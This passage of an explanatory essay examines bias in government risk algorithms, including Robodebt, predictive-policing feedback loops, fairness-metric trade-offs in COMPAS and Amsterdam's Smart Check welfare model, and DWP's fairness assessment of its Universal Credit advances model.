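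Between 2016 and 2019, about 526,000 people, roughly one Australian in 50, received illegitimate Robodebt notices. They had to pay or prove they didn't owe the money. Some took out loans or drew down their pensions, and journalists linked at least three suicides to the scheme. The government ended it in November 2019 after a court challenge, and later agreed to refund more than 380,000 people as part of a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. The scheme was meant to save billions but had a net cost of A$2.37 billion.

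The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that claimants could hardly ever reach a human decision-maker, and that ministers had given a false impression of how common welfare fraud was, since the true rate was below 0.1% of cases. The government kept defending the scheme and attacking its critics even after the failings became widely known in 2017.

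Less dramatic misreadings are common when agencies match records. England's Department for Education pays training providers for apprentices who are supposed to have jobs. It checked more than 250,000 new apprenticeships against payroll data and couldn't confirm employment for 7% of them, or around 17,500. According to the National Audit Office, the department is trying to establish whether these cases reflect fraud, error or records that failed to match. It is right to investigate the cause first, whereas Robodebt began by billing people.

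### Change after deployment

A model can also go wrong when the world that produced its data changes. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. It missed the 2009 pandemic and then overestimated flu from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many people blame a change in Google's own search engine, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. The model still counted those searches as signs of illness.

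Replacing an old computer system can have a similar effect. When MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old system, the agency transferred some of the data inaccurately and left out information from recently submitted paper documents. The software could therefore have flagged claimants as dishonest even when they had given the agency correct information.

The most studied change is one the system itself causes. Suppose two districts each have five offences a week that a patrol would notice. By chance, the police start with 11 recorded offences in district A and 10 in district B. They have one patrol, which goes wherever the records show more crime, and they record only what the patrol sees.

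| Time | Recorded offences in A | Recorded offences in B | True new offences in each district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 week | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| After 10 weeks | 61 | 10 | 50 |
| After 52 weeks | 271 | 10 | 260 |

After a year, district A appears to have 27 times as much crime as B. The patrol notices every offence in A but none in B, which it has never visited, so the records cannot correct the mistake. Osoba and colleagues define fairness in this setting by comparing the probability of discovery for people who commit the same crime.

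Dividing the patrol's time in proportion to the records is gentler but doesn't solve the problem. District A would get 11/21 of the time, or about 52%, and on average would produce 52% of the new records. The original gap would therefore remain after a year, even if crime was equal in both districts.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a random version of this rule. Each day, one officer goes to one of two districts, with a probability equal to that district's share of the recorded crime. They modelled this as an urn of coloured balls, in which drawing a colour can add another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the split between them eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and early luck. If A starts with 11 records and the other district with 10, and records are added one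 at a time, A's final share averages 52%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A long-run split of 65 to 35 would therefore be unremarkable, and would not be evidence that the districts differ in crime.

The model's result is more extreme if crime rates differ even slightly between the districts. When a visit has an 11% chance of finding a crime in one district and a 10% chance in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the first, because it gets more visits and also yields more records per visit.

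"Eventually" may be a very long time, though. If the police divided each year's patrols using only the previous year's records, the ratio between the districts would grow by about a tenth each year and go from equal to two to one in just over seven years. If they used all their records, starting with ten for each district, the second district would have about 10,000 records by the time the ratio reached two to one. The rule that always picks the top district does far more damage, starting in the first week.

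Ensign and colleagues also propose giving a discovery less weight when a patrol was more likely to be there. If A gets 52% of the patrols and produces 52% of the records, dividing each district's share of records by its share of patrols shows that crime in the two districts is equal. Their simulations with Oakland data used the same idea. But this correction needs some patrols in every district, because weighting cannot recover crime in a district that police never patrol. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop in their model but does not remove it.

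Lum and Isaac had simulated the loop a year earlier by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever PredPol's algorithm sent officers. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places. HRDAG wrote in its answers to critics that this would happen even if the original data had been perfectly representative. This result follows from the assumption that patrols increase recorded crime, and the 20% figure was a guess.

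### Tests with real patrols

Patrols might instead deter people from committing crimes, which could reduce recorded crime and shift officers elsewhere. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested this in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. The software divided the area into squares 500 feet across and assigned officers to patrol the 24 riskiest in each district on each shift. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which changed the squares selected. PredPol kept calculating the old selections in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers had been told to patrol with similar ones they were no longer told about.

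Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 offences per 1,000 squares, with no evidence that the crime had moved nearby. Officers also appeared to record more traffic offences, where they have more discretion. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. Fewer burglaries in a patrolled square would lower its future score. But police mostly find traffic and drug offences by looking, so patrols could increase the number recorded and lead to more patrols, as Lum and Isaac feared.

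Deterrence can also mislead a model, because a square that is quiet only while officers are there will look safe in the data. The effects differed by race, too. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell significantly, which widened the racial gap, and Jabri found weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. These results come from a working paper on one jurisdiction, but they are better evidence about real patrols than the earlier simulations.

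A randomised trial in Los Angeles seems more reassuring. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three police divisions where officers received a map of 20 target squares each day. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a human analyst drew it on the others, and the officers didn't know which. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares, but those squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions, and in the third they were lower in the algorithm's squares (8.5% against 14.9%).

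The trial is good evidence that switching from the analysts to the algorithm didn't make arrests much more biased in the short run. It doesn't show that either was unbiased, because both could have sent officers to the wrong places. The trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop that builds up over months, because it switched methods from day to day. Two of its three authors co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want a replication, though the randomisation makes the result harder to dismiss.

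Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol's method with traditional hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes were densest. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol's method detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight set-ups, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of officers sent to Black and White neighbourhoods.

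They also conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, so its early advantage might not last. But which method's bias grows fastest depends on the measure. Judged by those shares of officers, a hot-spot map that used only the last month's records drifted fastest in five of the eight set-ups. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, which suggests that a feedback loop will amplify whatever imbalance it starts with. The simulation treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes in the city, so it leaves out the bias already in Baltimore's records. It also leaves out the effect that Jabri found, because its patrols never deter anyone.

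### What better data can repair

Some of these problems have fairly direct remedies. Investigating a random sample of claims, as DWP and the IRS already do, provides outcomes for people nobody suspected. Surveys of crime victims can help correct for differences in reporting. Robodebt could have used actual fortnightly wages instead of averages.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already receives real-time earnings data from the tax authority and gets an alert when a claimant's pay changes. But the National Audit Office reports that each year since 2020-21, DWP has investigated only about half of the available alerts on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. A claimant's debt can keep growing if nobody acts on the alert.

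Records that contain too much data on poor people are harder to repair. To have the same data on everyone, a child welfare agency would need to know which wealthier parents had paid for therapy or addiction treatment, and few people would want it to. The practical alternative is to remove some of the data on poorer families and accept a model that may be less accurate.

Better data does not help when the records accurately describe unequal treatment. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups report a change in income a month late. Officials fine 400 in the first group and 200 in the second, and record every fine correctly. A model trained to predict fines will assign a 40% risk to the first group and a 20% risk to the second, and a larger dataset would produce the same figures.

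The department could instead train the model to predict late reporting, which was equally common in both groups. It would need files that record what people did separately from what officials decided about it. MiDAS's fraud findings would be useless for this, because the only conduct on file for many of the people accused was that they hadn't replied.

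## When does a difference between groups count as bias?

A system that flags one group more often than another may be treating that group unfairly, or the group may have more of whatever the system looks for. Analysts try to tell these apart by comparing the groups on several measures of fairness, but which group appears to be treated unfairly can depend on the measure. A model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications is a useful example of this because the city disclosed far more about it than governments usually do.

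The model, called Smart Check, predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". City staff trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. A team of investigative journalists published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

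| Measure | Definition | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Among flagged people, the share who did nothing wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Among people who did nothing wrong, the share flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

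The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures: the selection rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate. However, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so the model treated Dutch applicants worse when measured by the false discovery rate.

The last three measures all count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. The model wrongly flagged 137 of 1,000 Dutch applicants, which is 40% of the 346 it flagged and 26% of the 530 whose applications were fine. It wrongly flagged 177 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, which is 33% of the 530 it flagged and 44% of the 403 whose applications were fine. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about jailing innocent people, which can look like a small problem or a large one depending on whether the analyst divides the number of innocent prisoners by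 all prisoners or by all innocent people.

The false positive rate matters most to an honest applicant because it is their chance of being flagged. An investigator deciding how much to trust a flag needs the false discovery rate, which is one minus the hit rate. The selection rate doesn't depend on whether the flags were right, so it is most useful when there is no reliable record of the right answer.

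### How the measures are connected

A single equation connects these measures to the base rate (p), the share of a group that truly has the outcome, and to the true positive rate (TPR), the share of true cases that the model flags:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

Multiplying p by TPR gives the share of the group that the model flags correctly. FDR/(1 − FDR) is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying that share by this ratio gives the share of the group flagged wrongly. Dividing the result by 1 − p, the share of the group who did nothing wrong, gives the false positive rate.

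The Amsterdam figures reveal both missing quantities. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group who did nothing wrong, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 47% and 60%. The model correctly flagged 20.88% of all Dutch applicants and 35.36% of all non-Dutch applicants, which makes the true positive rates about 44% and 59%. Putting these numbers into the equation gives:

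- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.258
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

Both match the published false positive rates, apart from a small rounding difference, but they had to because the base rates came from the same figures. In a more independent check, the selection rate times the false discovery rate equals the false positive share for both groups, as it should.

The equation also shows how much of the gap comes from the base rates. If the model's flags had been equally reliable for both groups and had caught the same share of true cases in each, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 1.7 times (1.482/0.888) the rate for Dutch applicants.

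### The COMPAS dispute

The debate over these measures intensified with COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely an American defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. They found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

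Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. If COMPAS's high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups and it flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The real gap was bigger because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping the labels equally reliable, it would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders.

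This explanation doesn't make the gap harmless. If a high-risk label adds ten months to a sentence and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of two months longer in the group with the higher rate. Differences in age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge don't fully explain the gap either. After adjusting for them, Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

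### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova used the equation to prove that if base rates (p) differ and flags are equally reliable in both groups (equal FDR), the false positive rates and true positive rates can't both be equal. The useful exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, since both false positive rates are then zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone has set a threshold. They consider three conditions:

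- Calibration within groups: in each group, 40% of the people who score 0.4 are true cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who aren't true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who aren't true cases and y the average score of true cases. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

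p = py + (1 − p)x

which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If x is above zero, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. If x is zero, y must be 1, and the prediction is perfect.

Both results are about equality on all the measures at once. Neither implies that narrowing one gap must widen another, though people often say so. Lighthouse Reports, for example, writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, and calls this mathematically guaranteed. A counterexample is easy to build from Amsterdam's own base rates. Suppose a new model caught 45% of true cases among Dutch applicants with a false discovery rate of 35%, and 40% among non-Dutch applicants with a false discovery rate of 30%:

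| Measure | Dutch, new model | Non-Dutch, new model | Old gap (points) | New gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 32.6% | 34.1% | 18 | 2 |
| False discovery rate | 35.0% | 30.0% | 6 | 5 |
| False positive share | 11.4% | 10.2% | 4 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 21.5% | 25.4% | 18 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15 | 5 |

Every gap shrinks, although the base rates still differ by 13 points. Such a model would need somewhat better predictions for Dutch applicants, and it would miss more of the errors in non-Dutch applications. It is mathematically possible, but there is no evidence that Amsterdam could have built it.

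Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either prediction must get closer to perfect or the groups' base rates must get closer to equal. This still allows gaps that a department might accept. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates possible at different base rates. When they allowed gaps of up to five points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of flags, they found many solutions even for groups whose base rates differed by nearly 20 points.

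They then looked for fair selections in real data. In Ukrainian maths exam results, with base rates of 40% for rural students and 28% for urban ones, selections of anywhere from 5% to 90% of students could meet all three conditions. For the German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, they found none. However, the search selected students using their actual results. It therefore shows that a fair list exists, but doesn't show that a model could find it from what a school knows in advance. There is some evidence that practical methods can also get closer to meeting several conditions together. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted the outputs of existing models and improved several fairness measures at once with little loss of performance.

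### What happened in Amsterdam

The city's guide, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), says fairness has no universal definition. It tells project teams to ask whether they trust the labels, whether an intervention punishes or helps, and what the people affected think. For Smart Check, the city chose to equalise the false positive share so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable people.

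That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't ensure that honest applicants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who did nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the false positive rate would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one.

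The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, the opposite of the model's bias against non-Dutch people and men.

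To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and caseworkers found 60 non-Western and 40 Western applications investigation-worthy. If the data scientists give each of the 60 a weight of 50/60 and each of the 40 a weight of 50/40, and adjust the remaining cases to match, half of each group's applications count as investigation-worthy. The model is then less likely to use facts associated with nationality as signs of risk. This corrects the model if the original difference came from biased caseworkers, but it introduces an error if the difference was real.

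On the test data, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of Dutch government algorithms), the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable, and they probably became even more so because the model now flagged only the riskiest of these applicants. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, and the city had not checked for this.

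Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. This is hard to fix because, as Bell and colleagues show, splitting groups by a second trait never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it. No system can pass a fairness test for every conceivable group, so somebody has to decide which groups matter. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests limiting the test to groups with some social importance, because an auditor could always invent a group whose error rates differ.

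In mid-2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was mainly meant to help the city investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, but investigations went up, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to be right. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

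The extra investigations happened because caseworkers had found more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas they flagged only about 7% of people in normal practice. A model trained on such data will overestimate everyone's risk, so a threshold of 0.56 sends too many people to investigators. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed, the reweighting may have gone too far, or some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. That is 22% more women than men, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The city may therefore have abandoned the model partly because of noise, though the model's failure to find more errors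 was a good enough reason to stop.

Other parts of the evidence are also uncertain. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although both sets showed the same overall pattern.

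It also isn't clear which of the city's datasets produced the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive share matches the 30% from the first trial, but the base rates of 47% and 60% look more like those in the training data and almost certainly don't describe ordinary applicants.

Stopping the pilot put caseworkers back in charge of a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people, so it did not remove the bias from the city's decisions.

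### How parity can backfire

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that governments should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, rather than try to equalise error rates between groups. The costs and benefits of the decision set the threshold, as in the threshold rule for benefit claims. Error rates will usually differ between groups under such a policy even when nobody has discriminated.

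Suppose group A has 80 people with a 10% risk of wrongdoing and 20 with a 50% risk, while group B has 50 of each. The risk estimates are accurate, and the office flags everyone above 25%. In group A, it flags 20 people, including 10 of the 82 who did nothing wrong, so the false positive rate is 12%. In group B, it flags 50 people, including 25 of the 70 who did nothing wrong, so the rate is 36%. Group B's rate is about three times as high, even though the office treats any two people with the same risk the same way. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates average over everyone beyond the threshold, while discrimination by a decision-maker shows up at the threshold.

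Forcing false positive rates to match can hurt people in both groups. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the best threshold for holding a defendant before trial is a 25% risk of violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise the rates would then be to hold white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (One sentence of the paper reverses these thresholds, but the rest of its argument only works in this order.) A court would hold a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If most victims of violent crime live near the offender, Black neighbourhoods would suffer much of the harm from the releases.

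The argument is less convincing for benefit fraud, because the money belongs to the treasury and not to the claimant's neighbours. A more lenient threshold for non-Dutch applicants would cost taxpayers in general and spare those applicants some investigations. It could still harm a few of them, since people who receive too much may have to repay it later. Amsterdam had hoped Smart Check would save up to 125 people from debt collection. A stricter threshold for Dutch applicants would clearly harm honest people in that group.

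An agency can also equalise error rates in ways that help nobody. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same averaged score. Fewer of them then scored above the threshold, and the false positive rates became equal once the scores were barely better than guessing. A group's false positive rate would also fall if the police started arresting many low-risk people from that group and then released them all. The people wrongly held before would still be in jail, and the others would have been arrested for nothing.

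Calibration can also be abused. A bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood can have perfectly calibrated scores and still refuse nearly all the creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Ignoring a protected characteristic isn't a safe rule either. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk of reoffending.

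### When the base rates are wrong or unjust

The case for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, but the base rates behind them may be wrong. COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes, so they may be skewed in the same way as Oakland's drug records. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, where researchers think the racial distortion is smaller.

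Mislabelling can reverse which group appears worse off on a fairness measure. In Amsterdam, "investigation-worthy" was a caseworker's judgement, and the city admitted it was open to interpretation. Suppose caseworkers had wrongly given this label to 100 out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and the model flagged 60 of those 100. The true number of wrongly flagged people would then be 237 instead of 177, and the false discovery rate would be 45% instead of 33%. The Dutch rate was 40%, so non-Dutch applicants would now be worse off on the one measure that had shown Dutch applicants to be worse off.

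This is only an illustration, and the labels may have been wrong in the other direction, since by the city's measure the caseworkers were biased against Dutch applicants. But it shows that nobody can use the false discovery rate to clear a system of bias without first checking the labels.

A harder case is when the base rates are accurate but the difference between them is the result of injustice. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helped to produce differences like this, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring them accurately. They think policymakers should address the causes directly, because changing the scores doesn't make anyone less likely to reoffend.

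That is a fair point about the algorithm, but it does not fully justify the government's use of it. Suppose non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes because the city's forms are hard to follow in a second language. An accurate model would send more of these applicants to investigators, and the city would be penalising them for a problem it had created. Clearer forms would reduce the mistakes, whereas equalising the false positive rate would only spread the investigations more evenly.

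Whether a higher selection rate harms a group also depends on what happens after a flag. If a high score led to a phone call offering help with the form, a higher selection rate could be an advantage. Chouldechova similarly distinguishes risk scores that lead to harsher penalties from those that courts use to offer support.

### Where the law draws the line

Under discrimination law, whether a difference between groups is lawful generally depends on how it came about and whether the authority can justify it. The law generally doesn't require equal error rates. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. An authority generally can't defend such treatment by showing that the characteristic predicts fraud. Age is the main exception, which may be why it is the only protected characteristic that DWP's advances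 model uses.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An authority can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Courts usually ask whether the rule serves the aim, whether a less harmful rule would do so equally well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. European Union law takes a similar approach.

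On this approach, counting dual nationality as a risk factor, as the Dutch childcare system did, would be direct discrimination. Smart Check left nationality out, so the question would be whether it discriminated indirectly. A selection rate of 53% for one group and 35% for the other would be evidence of a disadvantage, which the city would then have to justify. Its aim is clearly legitimate, but a model that leads to more investigations without finding errors more reliably does little to prevent wrong payments. Using it would therefore be hard to call proportionate, whichever fairness measure the city had chosen.

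In 2022, the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That is a reason to doubt whether the city should use the algorithm at all, even if it had treated every group alike.

Legal and statistical ideas of fairness can also conflict. The most efficient way to equalise false positive rates is to give each group its own threshold, but that means treating two people with the same score differently because of their group. A department that did this to avoid indirect discrimination could be accused of direct discrimination. Reweighting may be easier to defend, because the finished model doesn't use nationality to score people.

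Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the US Constitution bars government from acting with a discriminatory purpose, while the rules against unjustified "disparate impact" come mostly from statutes on subjects such as jobs and housing. In the leading disparate impact case, from 1971, the Supreme Court rejected a power company's requirement that workers have a high school diploma to be promoted, because it shut out many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the work. The same racial gap would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

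A court may also strike down a system without deciding whether it discriminates. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a program for detecting welfare fraud that was used in poorer neighbourhoods, because the law behind it breached the right to privacy. They consider the judgment an important reminder that governments must be open about how they use personal data. But the ruling was closely tied to the facts of the case, so it gives other departments little guidance on how large a difference between groups they may accept.

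## How do auditors test for bias when they have the outcomes?

An auditor who knows which flags turned out to be right can compare how often the system flags each group and how often those flags are correct. One example is the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the machine learning model that scores requests for benefit advances. It covers the year to March 2025, when DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

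Before the 2025 assessment, which prints the ratios, DWP had done a similar analysis in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a charity, obtained the earlier analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, it found significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, but officials had blacked out the details that would show which age groups and nationalities fared worse.

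### Relative likelihood and the four-fifths rule

DWP's basic measure is the relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = share of a group with an outcome / share of the comparator group with that outcome

DWP compares each group with the largest group, such as UK nationals, because that makes the ratio more stable. If the model refers 4% of one group's requests to a caseworker and 2% of the largest group's, the relative likelihood of referral is 2. DWP also calculates the relative likelihood of a correct referral, which compares the groups' hit rates. It counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance.

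A ratio can differ from 1 by luck, so DWP calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true ratio 95% of the time. If the range excludes 1, DWP calls the difference statistically significant. A common approximation for the range is

ratio × e^(±1.96s), where s = √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people with the outcome. Suppose caseworkers refuse 97 of 500 referred requests from one group and 400 of 2,000 from another. The ratio is 0.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.18. With ten times as many cases, the interval would run from 0.91 to 1.03. DWP reports whether each ratio is significant but doesn't print the intervals or the counts used to calculate them.

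The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a press release from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. In a dataset that large, even trivial gaps in referral rates are statistically significant. DWP therefore also applies the four-fifths rule, under which a disparity is "notable" only if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25 (1/0.80).

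American regulators devised this rule for hiring, where they compare the shares of applicants who get the job. The result depends heavily on which outcome the auditor counts. If the model refers 2% of UK nationals and 4.54% of other people, the ratio of referral rates is 2.27. But the ratio of the shares not referred is 95.46/98, or 0.97, which passes easily. DWP used the stricter test by comparing referral rates. Counting the good outcome, as the hiring rule does, would have hidden the disparity.

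These are the main results:

| Group | Comparator | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood of correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
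| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio in the table except the 0.97 differs significantly from 1. DWP describes age as the only protected characteristic here, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

The assessment also reports that the model was 49.24 times as likely to refer claimants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44, with a hit rate 0.23 times as high. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact figure means little because the older group makes up only 0.1% of the data, or perhaps 1,000 people. The gap also isn't evidence about older people in general, because people that old can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits.

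The age ratios put an upper limit on the share of requests the model flags, which DWP keeps secret. Even if the model flagged everyone aged 66 and over, it would have flagged only about 2% (100/49.24) of those aged 35 to 44. The size of that group, which is the largest, and the ratios for the other age groups imply that the model flags fewer than 4% of all requests.

### The outcome test and DWP's reading

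DWP considers a result good when the two ratios point in the same direction, reasoning that the model should refer a group more often if that group's requests contain more fraud. By this standard, the results for couples, people who reported an illness and claimants under 35 are good, while those for claimants aged 45 and over need attention. The assessment is inconsistent about non-UK nationals. It says in one place that their referrals were as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, and in another that they were less likely.

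The outcome test, which economists usually credit to Gary Becker, compares only hit rates, the shares of investigations that find wrongdoing. If an official needs less evidence to investigate people from one group, more of those investigations will find nothing, so a low hit rate suggests that the official treats that group more strictly.

This test shows no sign of a stricter standard for non-UK nationals, even though the model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals. The National Audit Office lists them among the groups that the model refers too often, but the hit rates alone don't support that. Still, if the same share of referrals is wrong in both groups, a request from a non-UK national is about 2.3 times as likely to lead to a wrongful referral.

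The result for couples looks much worse. The model referred them 17% less often than single claimants, but those referrals were 76% less likely to be correct. If 20% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 5% of the referrals of couples would be. That suggests the model refers couples on much weaker evidence, yet DWP calls the result good because both ratios are below 1. The result for people who reported an illness has the same problem, but it is less severe. The 16-to-24 age group has a high hit rate, so the model may be treating them leniently even though it refers many of them.

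DWP's test is flawed because it uses the hit rate to measure how much fraud there is in a group, when the hit rate covers only the requests the model referred. An accurate model with a single threshold would refer more requests from a group with more fraud, but its hit rates could be about the same in every group. The results for non-UK nationals roughly fit this pattern, which DWP plans to correct.

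A low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that more honest people in the group face a check. If h is the hit rate for single claimants, the share of couples' requests that lead to a wrongful referral, divided by the same share for single claimants, is

0.83 × (1 − 0.24h) / (1 − h)

This equals 1 when h is about 21%. Below that, couples face fewer wrongful referrals than single claimants, and above it they face more. DWP doesn't publish h.

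### Why hit rates can mislead

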